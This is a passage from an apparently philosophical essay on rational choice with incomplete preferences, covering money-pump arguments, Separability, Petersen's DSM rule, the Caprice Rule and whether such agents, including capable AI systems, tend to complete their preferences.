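In the single-souring pump, the person's earlier decision depends on what we assume they would do when the recruiter offers A−. If they would keep B, the earlier decision is between A and B, and they may choose either. If they would take A−, the earlier decision is between A and A−, so they keep A. The solutions are A and B, and the person prefers neither to the other, so they may keep A or swap it for B and keep B.

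Gustafsson's principle of caution treats A− as something that might happen to the person after the swap, whereas the splitting procedure lets them decide what will happen by choosing a plan. In the Precaution Money Pump, the procedure permits A or B but rules out paying the recruiter, because the person can plan to keep A and prefers that plan to either pay cut.

The person still has to carry out the plan they chose. Rabinowicz's agents do so unless they have "a positive reason for deviation", and someone holding B has no such reason to switch to A−. But if the person ignored their plan and solved the rest of the decision tree again at that point, they would find both A− and B acceptable.

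Even with splitting, Strong Maximality does not guarantee that a sophisticated agent with Suzumura consistent preferences will be opportunistic (Proposition 4). Petersen explains that backward induction compares options locally, but an option that is acceptable in a small comparison can be unacceptable in a larger one. Changing the scores in the teacher example shows this.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
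|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 55–75 |
| Bob | 60–70 | 68–78 |
| Carol | 65–85 | 50–60 |

By the teacher's method, Ann now ranks above Bob because of maths, and Bob ranks above Carol because of English. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher still doesn't rank those two. The rankings contain no cycles, so they are Suzumura consistent.

Suppose the teacher must either give the prize to Carol now or shortlist Ann and Bob and choose between them next week. Working backwards, the teacher predicts that they would choose Ann next week. The decision now is therefore between Carol and Ann, whom the teacher can't rank, so Strong Maximality permits giving the prize to Carol. But the teacher ranks Bob above Carol and could have given him the prize. Bob was the only reason not to choose Carol, and he dropped out of the comparison because the teacher would choose Ann over him.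 Splitting can't help, because next week's choice was already settled.

This can't happen under certainty if preferences are transitive, because the teacher would then also rank Ann above Carol. In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) stated that the negative result also holds for ordinary maximality. Even if incomplete preferences contain no cycles, maximality with backward induction does not guarantee dynamic consistency.

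Under certainty, backward induction with splitting always leads to a strongly maximal result if the agent uses DSM (Proposition 5). When the teacher compares Carol with Ann, both satisfy clause (a). But only Ann was strongly maximal when the teacher considered all three pupils, so clause (b) removes Carol and the teacher makes the shortlist. In general, a result that is strongly maximal in the whole tree survives every local comparison on the way back to the first node, where clause (b) removes any surviving result that is not strongly maximal. Suzumura consistency ensures that at least one strongly maximal result exists.

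Proposition 6 covers uncertainty without requiring that probabilities be independent of later plans. It therefore applies to puzzles such as the sequential version of Newcomb's problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, in which somebody predicts what the agent will do and arranges the options accordingly. But it guarantees only that the agent carries out a plan that is strongly maximal among the feasible ones, meaning the plans it would actually go through with. In the case of the law firm that can read people, a sophisticated person knows that they would haggle in the interview. Accepting the standard salary is not a feasible plan for them, so they probably don't get the interview. They do as well as they can given their predictable behaviour, but somebody who could be trusted not to haggle would do better.

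### Sticking to the plan

A resolute chooser picks an acceptable plan at the start and carries it out. For example, they decide on Monday to accept the standard salary, get the interview, and don't haggle, even though by then they would prefer to. Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute choosers because they never end up following a plan that was unacceptable at the start, so none is needed.

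In the single-souring pump, a resolute chooser and someone using DSM both refuse A− after swapping A for B, but for different reasons. The resolute chooser refuses because they planned to keep B, and the person using DSM refuses because A was available and they preferred it to A−. The two can differ in the single-sweetening case. A resolute chooser who planned on B turns down A+ when it is offered, while a naive chooser using DSM may change their mind and take it, since both outcomes were acceptable from the start. DSM therefore requires less commitment. It also never requires someone to act against their present preferences, whereas resolute choice may.

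Resolute choice and DSM both give up separability, the requirement that a choice at a node depend only on the options still available there. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) considers a decision maker who has complete preferences but dislikes bets with unknown odds. This person can avoid dominated strategies by enforcing the strategy that looked best at the start. But when the paper changes a payoff in a part of the tree the person has already left behind, they must choose differently at a later node, even though the remaining options are the same. Likewise, under DSM, a person holding B may take A− if the recruiter's offer is their first, but not if they gave up A to get B.

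The paper also points out that without separability, solving the end of the tree in isolation may give the wrong answer, so backward induction is at best an auxiliary tool. Clause (b) therefore has to refer to the whole tree even when the agent works backwards through it.

### What the proofs assume

Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from one node to the next, so the propositions don't cover Ulysses. He also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, although the representation theorem he borrows from Richard Bradley's later work allows imprecise ones.

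The agent must also know the tree well enough to assign probabilities to its branches. Petersen separately extends the rule to agents that discover new branches, and those results mainly concern whether the agent comes to act as if its preferences were complete.

The propositions hold for trees of any size, provided the number of plans is finite, although some critics suspected that rules such as these succeed only in very small trees. But applying DSM to a large tree may take a great deal of computation, since a series of just twenty choices between two options has more than a million possible results. A real agent would have to approximate, and the propositions don't cover approximations. They refute the claim that agents with gaps must be exploitable, because they prove that a safe rule exists for such agents, but they don't prove that a capable machine would adopt it.

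Under certainty, the rule doesn't forbid much more than it needs to for safety, because the agent can still reach every strongly maximal result. Petersen's later article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

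DSM does not specify how the agent should pick when it permits several plans. When the results are known, the person can toss a coin between A and B without harm, as long as they respect clause (b) afterwards. But *Choosing How to Choose* (2025) finds that under the popular decision rules for imprecise probabilities, a strategy of choosing at random among the permitted options is often impermissible by the rules' own standards. The rules often require the agent to coordinate its picks across the different decisions it might face, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

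## May options already given up settle a present choice?

Under the Caprice Rule and DSM, an agent who has given up A may not take A−. In his forcing argument, Gustafsson assumes that once A is unavailable, taking A− can't be irrational. The disagreement is about Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of taking an option at a node doesn't depend on any part of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.

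### One offer, two histories

Dina and Emil both hold the orchestra's contract, B, and a recruiter offers each of them A−, the law firm's contract at a lower salary, in exchange. They have the same preferences, including the preferential gap between law and music, and they care only about their careers and money. This morning Dina held A, the firm's contract at full salary, and swapped it for B. Emil won his contract at an audition and had never had an offer from the firm before.

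If Separability is true, the same verdict applies to Emil and Dina. Neither prefers B to A−, so neither would be irrational to accept A−. Under the Caprice Rule, Emil may accept A− but Dina may not, because she could have had A.

They face identical futures. If both accept, they will do the same job for the same pay, and if both refuse, they will play in the same orchestra. Anyone who thinks that only Dina must refuse has to explain why a contract she can no longer get should matter.

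A person's history can matter when it changes what they are choosing between. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson's explanation is that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he lost the toss is a different outcome from giving it to him after he won. This explanation can't apply to Dina, because we stipulated that she cares only about her career and her money.

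### Is A a sunk cost?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls the lost chance of A a sunk cost. Someone who finds a film dull won't get the ticket money back by staying to the end, so the price of the ticket is no reason to stay. Likewise, Dina can't get A back by refusing A−. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily irrational to pay for it once one can no longer get it for free.

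Gustafsson considers one way Dina's earlier choice could bear on her present one. She could assume that her choice this morning was rational and ask what she must do now for that to be true, which decision theorists call forward induction. By this reasoning, giving up A made sense only if she was going to keep B, so she should keep B. Gustafsson objects that nothing explains why the rationality of this morning's choice should matter to her this afternoon.

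But the comparison with the film is imperfect. The ticket money is gone whether the person stays or leaves. Dina has given up A, but she hasn't yet lost anything by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer A to B. She will be $1,000 worse off than she could have been in the same career only if she now takes A−. Honouring sunk costs is also usually a problem because it leads people to do what they would rather not do, such as sit through a bad film. Dina can refuse A− without giving up anything she would rather have, because she doesn't prefer it to B.

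Gustafsson can accept all of this. Separability implies only that Dina wouldn't be irrational to take A−, not that she must take it. He asks what reason she now has to rule it out. If she answers that she could have had A, she is only comparing A− with an option she no longer has.

Gustafsson gives the same answer to the complaint that money-pump arguments assume agents without memory. The critic who made that complaint proposed that an agent should look at the whole decision tree, pick an ending in which nobody has money-pumped it, and stick to a plan for reaching that ending. Replying to a similar proposal in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Gustafsson said that his objection does not depend on how good an agent's memory is.

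He is right that his argument doesn't require forgetfulness. But Dina can't choose between B and A− on their merits alone, so she needs some other way to decide. She could reasonably toss a coin, even though the toss has nothing to do with the merits of law or music. Her history has nothing to do with them either, but if she uses it to decide, she keeps B, whereas tossing a coin would cost her $1,000 half the time. So she has a good reason to make a habit of using her history to decide, even if she has no reason to refuse A− once she is holding B.

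### Looking back without acting against a preference

Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* includes a short proof that an agent that uses its past options in this way never has to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

1. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule bars it from taking X because it prefers A to X.
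2. Suppose this forces it to act against a preference. Then it has to take some other option, Y, although it prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, it also prefers A to Y. So turning down A could lead only to things it considers worse than A.
4. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and kept A, so it would never have reached this point.

Thornley adds that the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes. The person whose orchestra went bankrupt then had to choose between A− and A−−, but they didn't see the bankruptcy coming, so their case is not a counterexample.

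The proof shows that an agent with a rule about the past never has to harm itself to obey it. But it doesn't give Dina a reason to think that taking A− would be irrational, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks she needs such a reason.

John Broome's example of Abraham and Isaac, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, makes the Caprice Rule look less harmless. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac, so he sets out. At the foot of the mountain he could still turn back, but this would be worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Staying at home corresponds to A, the sacrifice to B and turning back to A−. Under the rule, Abraham may not turn back because he has already given up the better option of staying at home, so he has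 to sacrifice Isaac.

Most of us would say that Abraham may turn back, whatever he gave up by setting out. That is some evidence for Separability, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of us also think that saving Isaac is simply better, in which case there is no gap in preferences and the rule doesn't forbid turning back. Still, the case shows that a requirement to respect past options can be hard to accept when the stakes are high, even though it seems trivial with two job contracts.

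### What resolute choice adds

McClennen and Gauthier go further and hold that a rational person sometimes follows a plan against their present preferences. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the time they are due to drink it, they will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain them nothing. Since they know this tonight, they probably can't form the intention.

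McClennen and Gauthier think the person should plan to drink the toxin and then drink it. On their view, being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and people who always choose the best action available at the moment don't get the million. Others find it absurd that rationality could require someone to make themselves ill for nothing.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects Separability because of updatelessness, an idea with a similar motivation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned where in the decision tree it would end up. Such an agent would drink the toxin and collect the money, but it too would have to act against its preferences when it drank.

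Gustafsson devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to resolute choice and distinguishes six versions of it.

| Approach | What changes when someone adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | They follow the plan even if they prefer not to | It is irrational to choose against one's own preference |
| Revision | Their preferences change to favour the plan | If they must change their preferences to escape a pump, the old ones still seem irrational |
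| Constraint | They become unable to depart from the plan | People remain able to break their plans, and a way to bind oneself would be an extra option in the tree |
| Second-order | They gain a desire to be steadfast, which outweighs their other preferences | Their overall preferences should already include any such desire |
| Fine-grained | They prefer outcomes that they reach by sticking to the plan | It is irrational to care about this for its own sake |
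| Conservative | They follow the plan unless they prefer not to | If they don't prefer to follow it, departing from it isn't irrational |

In objecting to the fine-grained approach, he limits what a rational person may care about. He acknowledges that this departs from purely formal decision theory, which lets people care about anything. But without some limit, no series of trades would count as a loss, because the trader might have wanted to make that series of trades, just as the pizza-eater might have wanted to go round in a circle.

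Someone with circular preferences will at some point want to abandon their plan, so they need one of the stronger approaches. Dina needs only the conservative approach. On the Forum, Gustafsson described a policy like Thornley's as a version of the conservative approach. The Caprice Rule depends on the options an agent has turned down, while the conservative approach depends on the plans the agent has adopted, so the match isn't exact, but the same objection applies to both.

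Gustafsson makes that objection using the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump, where the person can keep A or take B−. Suppose they had planned to keep A. They never preferred that plan to one ending in B−, since they have no preference between A and B−. They ruled out B− only because they could have had B, and that reason lapsed when B became unavailable. If they take B−, their earlier refusal of B will look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't make them irrational now.

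This is a good argument that the person has no duty to keep A, but it doesn't show that there is anything wrong with keeping it. Michael Bratman would probably dispute even the first point, because he thinks there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. People can carry out complicated projects only if they don't reopen every decision that could have gone either way. This is a reason to be the kind of person who keeps to plans, but Gustafsson would still ask why such a person has a reason to keep to this particular one.

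McClennen thinks of a resolute chooser as a series of selves who cooperate. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jean-Yves Jaffray asks why the later selves should cooperate. He suggests that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. Those reasons may not be enough to persuade the self who has to drink the toxin after the money has arrived. Dina's later self has much less reason to object, since she gives up nothing she prefers by keeping B.

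### Judging by what was open or by what is open now

Rabinowicz holds in *Money Pump with Foresight* that rationality is a local requirement on actions. This view fits Separability, because Dina's second trade meets this requirement if we judge it on its own.

But a local view also makes it harder to condemn her two trades together. Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves somebody irrational. He questions the inference by comparing circular preferences with beliefs that violate Reflection, a principle requiring people's present beliefs to fit the beliefs they expect to have later.

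Gustafsson's argument combines two standards. When he calls Dina's pair of trades irrational, he compares A− with A, which was available this morning. When he clears the second trade, he compares A− only with B. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) identifies a similar problem in an argument for expected utility theory by Peter Hammond. (The separability in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) is a different principle, about uncertainty. It requires that what happens if it rains not affect how one ranks one's options for the case in which it stays dry.)

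The paper's example is Frieda, who faces a draw from 100 tickets. Before the draw, she prefers a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the tickets to one that pays $1 million on those ten and one more. She doesn't have to choose until she learns that the winning ticket is one of these eleven. Her options are then $1 million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She now prefers the certain million and takes it, although she would have chosen the gamble before the draw.

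Teddy Seidenfeld argues that such agents do nothing irrational, because the better course isn't really available to them. McClennen thinks their behaviour is irrational but that they could avoid it by being resolute. The paper traces this disagreement to two views of what an agent's ends are. Seidenfeld's defence works if the agent's preferences among uncertain prospects help to define her ends, while McClennen's view works if only her preferences among outcomes do, so that prospects are merely means.

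The paper also argues that Hammond's argument fails even if preferences among prospects do help to define Frieda's ends. If only her preferences among the prospects still open to her count, she should take the million. If the preferences that count are those she still has among the prospects open at the start, she should gamble. Hammond's argument requires her to satisfy both standards, but accepting either one gives no reason to impose the other.

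If only open options count, Dina's second trade was fine, and it is hard to see what was wrong with the first, since she didn't prefer A to B and nobody was going to make her give up B. If A still counts after she has traded it away, her mistake was to take A−. Gustafsson's proof places the mistake in the first trade, but he condemns the pair of trades by counting A and clears the second trade by ignoring it. He could consistently reply that a sequence and a single choice are different things to assess, but someone who cares only about what is open now has little reason to accept that.

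Frieda can't satisfy both standards without changing her preferences, but Dina can. If Dina keeps B, she prefers neither A nor A− to what she has. This seems to me the strongest reply to the charge that she treats a sunk cost as a reason. The difference between what Dina and Emil do is harmless by every preference that either of them has, so Dina is not irrational to refuse because of her history. It is less clear whether she would be irrational to accept, and Gustafsson may be right that she wouldn't.

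### A norm is not a forecast

Even if Gustafsson is right that Separability is a norm of rationality, it doesn't follow that a capable agent will choose as if its past options didn't matter. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that philosophers usually take money pumps to show that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while writers on AI take them to show that sufficiently advanced machines will satisfy it. Gustafsson's claims are about what rationality requires. He says his argument against circular preferences isn't meant to show that avoiding such preferences is useful, and he doesn't assume that anyone is likely to meet a money pump.

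An agent can take its past into account without violating Separability. If neither A− nor B is irrational for Dina, she may keep B every time she faces this choice. Gustafsson accepts that the conservative approach conflicts with Separability only when someone presents it as a requirement of rationality. A machine could have the same habit without anyone claiming that rationality requires it. By Gustafsson's principles, the machine's mistake would be giving up A in the first place, but that mistake would never leave it worse off as long as the habit held.

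Obeying his principles can cost much more. In the Precaution Money Pump, someone who accepts all of them pays $1,000 to avoid the later offers, whereas someone who follows the Caprice Rule ends up with A or B at full salary. If developers kept whichever machine did better by its own preferences, they would keep the one that violated the principles.

A norm of rationality can be correct even when an agent does better by breaking it. Derek Parfit imagined an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. Begging a robber to shoot one's children is irrational, but taking the drug was clever. Likewise, a capable agent that could shape its own habits might choose one that is irrational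 under a true theory of rationality.

On the Forum, Gustafsson wrote that he doesn't see why consequentialism, which he takes to include Separability, would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. This is reasonable if we are asking what rationality requires, since the answer shouldn't depend on what an agent is made of. But he also said that lots of people may be irrational. If people can violate the norm and still be highly capable, we need a further reason to think that machines won't violate it.

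His more telling point is that agents can also avoid these pumps by having complete preferences, so wanting to avoid them isn't enough to justify a rule that takes past options into account. An engineer whose machine kept losing money this way could fill the gaps in its preferences or give it a record of the options it had turned down. Either would work, and the engineer might choose whichever cost less.

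Separability does reduce the computation that planning requires. Jaffray explains that an agent that satisfies both Separability and dynamic consistency can solve a decision tree from the end, one piece at a time. Without Separability, the obvious alternative is to compare all the strategies at the start, which may take too much computation even in medium-sized problems. He proposes a compromise in which each later self rules out a decision only if every strategy containing it is dominated. This prevents money pumps, but he constructs a case in which the agent still ends up with a dominated strategy.

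Dina's record of refused offers could be quite short. If her preferences are transitive, she can forget any refused offer that is worse than another she has refused, because the better one rules out everything the worse one would. The record has to be longer if it also includes options she could have reached but was never offered, and she then needs to know the decision tree as well as her own past.

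## Does following such a rule amount to having complete preferences?

Under the Caprice Rule or DSM, Dina always refuses A− once she has swapped A for B. Someone who saw only these refusals would conclude that she prefers the orchestra to the worse-paid legal job, although she has no preference between them. So perhaps these rules protect an agent with preferential gaps only by filling those gaps. In that case, the people who expected capable agents to have complete preferences were more or less right, even if the theorems they cited didn't prove it.

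### A contract between two pizza-eaters

Wentworth gave up his claim that a committee with vetoes wastes nothing when a colleague, Nate Soares, pointed out that the members could make contracts with each other. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell use this idea to argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them.

The two members of their pizza committee, John and David, have different tastes.

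| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Without a contract, John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract giving up both vetoes. The committee now has complete preferences, ranking sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

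Whether both of them gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose on 20 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| Contract | Expected pizzas over 100 evenings | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 mushroom, 80 anchovy | 120 | 260 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 20 anchovy, 80 pepperoni | 260 | 220 |
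| John gives up his veto, and David has a one-in-four chance of having to give up his | 80 anchovy, 20 pepperoni | 140 | 280 |

David would refuse the plain contract because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the two parties draw lots when they sign, with the odds set so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. On average, the contract then only replaces mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, and both parties expect to gain.

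If the draw lets David keep his veto, the committee still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. This gap is harmless, because the committee now prefers both to mushroom and we can assign them the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete only if the system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Before the contract, the committee preferred pepperoni to mushroom and had no preference between anchovy and either of them. The person choosing between law and music likewise prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them.

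Without strong incompleteness, a missing preference works like a tie. Suppose a system has no preference between X and Y, and prefers X to Z. It must also rank Y against Z, since otherwise X, Z and Y would form the forbidden pattern. It can't prefer Z to Y, because transitivity would then make it prefer X to Y, and it has no preference between those two. So it prefers Y to Z. In general, if the system has no preference between two options, they compare the same way with everything else. They can therefore be assigned the same utility, so the system has a utility function.

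Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. While a system has them, some contract would improve its results. Once no such contract remains, the system maximises utility. A single agent could get the same benefit by committing itself in advance or modifying its own preferences. In the single-sweetening case, the law-leaning member of the person's committee allows the first swap and the music-leaning member allows the second, so the person ends up with A+ instead of A.

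The contract can fail if the members cannot agree or if they expect different offers, in which case there may be no odds that suit both. The trades must also be possible. A commenter imagined two people who would each have to accept an arrangement in which he himself is dead before the pair could move to a better one. No contract can arrange this, because death cannot be reversed. If a necessary trade has no chance of happening, the system gains nothing by filling the gap, though Wentworth noted that it loses nothing either.

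### Who would want to sign?

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their committee's members to ignore the future whenever they trade, yet sign a contract entirely for the sake of future trades. Thornley starts from this oddity in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, replying that a short-sighted veto is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Someone who follows the Caprice Rule and knows that A+ is coming swaps A for B without a contract. They never end up with A, so the contract has nothing to improve.

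If the person doesn't know that A+ is coming, they may miss it without knowing, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. An agent that does foresee its options can avoid the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth answered that real agents often look ahead without knowing which offers they will get. According to Thornley, such an agent can assign a probability to each possible offer and compare the resulting gambles. It won't choose a gamble if it knows of another it prefers, and gambles it doesn't know about can't influence its choice.

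Somebody else could still fill the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might shape a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley grants this, but points out that it is a different argument from the traditional one, in which a capable agent notices its own losses and corrects itself. The designer may also have nothing to gain. Suppose two situations are equally likely:

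- Taking B leads to an offer of A+, so taking A is a mistake.
- Taking A leads to an offer of B+, the orchestra's contract with $1,000 more, so taking B is a mistake.

If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving the agent a fixed preference between A and B doesn't help. If the situation with A+ instead has a probability of 60%, a designer who makes the agent always take B can reduce the chance of a mistake to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

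Commitments can also help short-sighted agents whose preferences have no relevant gap. Suppose John and David have a pepperoni pizza, and a crowd of vegetarians is offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. The committee should swap pepperoni for mushroom and then mushroom for sausage, but both members veto the first swap because they like mushroom less than pepperoni. They rank the three toppings in the same order, so the veto does not result from incomplete preferences. Thornley takes this to show that the contract is mainly a remedy for short-sightedness.

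### Would the agent pay to fill the gap?

In the discussion of the contract, another commenter tried to turn it into a money pump. Before the recruiter makes any offers, the person can either keep their gap or fill it so that they always swap A for B. Suppose that if they keep the gap, they judge each trade alone and toss a fair coin when they have no preference. They have a 50% chance of A, a 25% chance of B and a 25% chance of A+. If they fill the gap, they always make the first swap and toss the coin only at the second, so they have a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of A+.

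Filling the gap seems better because it replaces A with options that the person never likes less, so the commenter suggested that the recruiter could charge them a small fee for it. But "never likes less" includes options that they can't rank against A. For example, the person's preferences might be those shared by two utility functions, one that rates music far above law and one that rates it far below.

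| | Function that favours music | Function that favours law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | −10 |
| Keep the gap: 25% B, 25% A+, 50% A | 2.75 | −2.25 |
| Fill the gap: 50% B, 50% A+ | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Fill it without changing the chance of B: 25% B, 75% A+ | 3.25 | −1.75 |

Filling the gap doubles the chance of B, which is excellent on one function and terrible on the other. Filling the gap this way is therefore better on one function and worse on the other, so the person has no preference between filling it and keeping it, and no reason to pay.

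The commenter noticed the mistake and repaired the pump by holding the chance of B fixed, as Wentworth and Lorell do. The resulting lottery, shown in the last row, beats keeping the gap by half a point on both functions. So a person who tosses coins in this way does better by completing their preferences.

But only someone who might keep A faces the lottery with a 50% chance of A. That person must either judge each trade in isolation or not know about the second offer, and someone who doesn't know about it can't compare these lotteries. Someone who follows DSM, or the Caprice Rule with foresight, always makes the first swap, so they already have some mixture of B and A+. Any change to the mixture moves probability between B and A+, which is better according to one function and worse according to the other. The commenter had mistakenly thought that the Caprice Rule sometimes permits keeping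 A, and withdrew the pump on realising that it doesn't.

So the agent has no reason to fill its gaps, but it may have no reason to keep them either. Agents usually protect their preferences because different ones would lead them to choose things they now disprefer. If the person came to prefer law to music, they would choose law, but they don't now disprefer law to music. Thornley calls this indifference to completing one's preferences an unsolved problem. A gap could disappear by accident, or because somebody else wanted it to, and the agent would not resist.

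### Permitted, required and chosen

Another reader of Thornley's reply asked whether the Caprice Rule just completes an agent's preferences slowly. Each time the agent chooses between options it has not ranked, it seems to add a preference, and after enough choices its preferences might be complete. Petersen coined the term "trammelling" for this process, in which repeated choice shrinks the agent's set of permissible options.

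Following the Caprice Rule doesn't give Dina complete preferences. When she swaps A for B, she doesn't come to prefer B to A. If the recruiter offers A again tomorrow, she may take it, though she may not take A−. In effect, the rule sets a minimum acceptable contract for each career, which is the best one she has turned down in that career so far. She remains free to choose between law and music as long as both contracts are at least as good as their minimums.

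Petersen, in a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, distinguishes what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it was free to go either way. Similarly, once Dina has swapped A for B, we can predict that she will refuse A−. If she knew about all the offers in advance, A− was never permissible, so her set of permissible results has not shrunk. The same is true when the decision tree contains chance events with known probabilities, because a plan covers every contingency.

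This would only be a point about words if some complete ranking permitted the same plans. Petersen gives a case in which none does, provided that we value each choice separately. Suppose a person takes two one-year contracts, one after the other. This year the firm offers its standard salary (A) and the orchestra offers $1,000 above its standard salary (B+). Next year the firm offers the extra $1,000 (A+) and the orchestra offers its standard salary (B). The table shows the two-year totals on the utility function that leans toward law, where B+ is worth 6, and on the one that leans toward music, where B+ is worth 11.

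| This year | Next year | Total on u₁, which leans toward law | Total on u₂, which leans toward music |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 21 | 11 |
| B+ | A+ | 17 | 17 |
| B+ | B | 11 | 21 |
| A | B | 15 | 15 |

DSM forbids only the plan in the last row, which gets the person a year in each career without either bonus. A single utility function that permitted the other three plans would have to give them equal totals. The first two differ only in this year's contract, so A and B+ would need the same utility. The second and third differ only in next year's contract, so A+ and B would also need the same utility. But B+ must have a higher utility than B, and A+ a higher utility than A, so B+ would need a higher utility than its own, which is impossible.

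A utility function can't reproduce what the rule permits, even if it assigns the same number to all three two-year careers directly instead of adding the years. An extra dollar in one career would then make it the only permissible plan, whereas this person would still be free to choose any of the three. Petersen presents his general claim about known decision trees as a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and readers who reject his distinction between permitted and chosen options won't accept it.

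### Offers nobody saw coming

The argument depends on the agent knowing all its available plans at the start. Suppose Dina swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A− for B. She never considered the three options together. To protect her from a loss, Petersen extends DSM so that it covers all the options in both the old decision tree and the new one. The extended rule requires her to keep B. Petersen accepts that one could call this trammelling, since without that history she would have been free to choose either B or A−.

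He proves three results that limit this effect, all for trees without chance events.

According to Proposition 7, no trammelling occurs if the surprise adds no new outcomes. Suppose Dina takes B and then discovers that she can still go back to A. Both were permissible when she started, and the discovery gives her nothing she prefers to A or B, so she may still choose either.

Proposition 8 covers surprises of any kind, for agents with transitive preferences. The agent can still choose any available option if it can't rank any of these options against each other and prefers nothing, available or not, to any of them. In that case, nothing it gave up earlier can count against any of them.

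Proposition 9 gives a minimum number of options that are safe from trammelling, meaning that the agent's choice between them stays free. The options are divided into comparability classes, so that the agent can rank two options if and only if they are in the same class. There are at least as many safe options as classes, because the best option in each class meets the condition in Proposition 8.

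Suppose the firm and the orchestra each have three possible salaries. Dina's two comparability classes are then {A−, A, A+} and {B−, B, B+}. If she has offers of both A+ and B+, she may choose either, however many surprises she has had. The proposition does not guarantee this for the other contracts. For example, if she has given up A+ and now has to choose between A and B, the rule requires her to take B.

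Petersen is right that an agent with two classes never completes its preferences entirely. But the guarantee covers only the best option in each class, and the classes may not exist. In our earlier example, someone with a gap between law and music might still prefer a legal career with an extra million dollars to music. They can rank that career against both A and B but can't rank A against B, so their options don't divide into classes. If a higher salary is always conceivable, there is also no best legal career, and Proposition 8 doesn't apply. Such a person won't necessarily lose their freedom to choose, since that happens only when they have actually passed up something better, but we can't conclude much from the propositions about how often it will happen.

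### Does the gap close on the first day?

Wentworth was not persuaded. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On his view, all the trammelling happens at that first step. We may not know in advance which complete preferences the agent will act on, but he didn't see why that should mean no trammelling has occurred.

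Petersen answered that choosing a plan doesn't change which plans were permissible. Someone who is offered A, A+ and B may take B today and A+ when they get the same offer next week, so today's choice doesn't show that they prefer B.

The two-year contracts show why both of them are partly right. Someone who takes A and then A+ seems to love the law, someone who takes B+ and then B seems to love music, and someone who takes B+ and then A+ seems to want only the bonus. We could explain any one of these careers with a utility function, so watching one person go through one tree would never reveal the gap. But we would need a different function for each career, and we couldn't know in advance which one to use, so the gap still matters to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

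Wentworth put his objection more precisely by asking about revealed preferences, the preferences we would infer from an agent's behaviour. DSM takes one set of preferences as its input, but the agent's behaviour under the rule may suggest another. A gap in the input preferences therefore doesn't guarantee behaviour that only a gap would explain.

Petersen replied that choices reveal rather little about preferences. Someone who takes A when they could have had B may prefer A, be indifferent between the two, or have a preferential gap. If the results are uncertain, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so it can't by itself identify both their beliefs and their preferences. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when researchers can't choose which menus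 people face.

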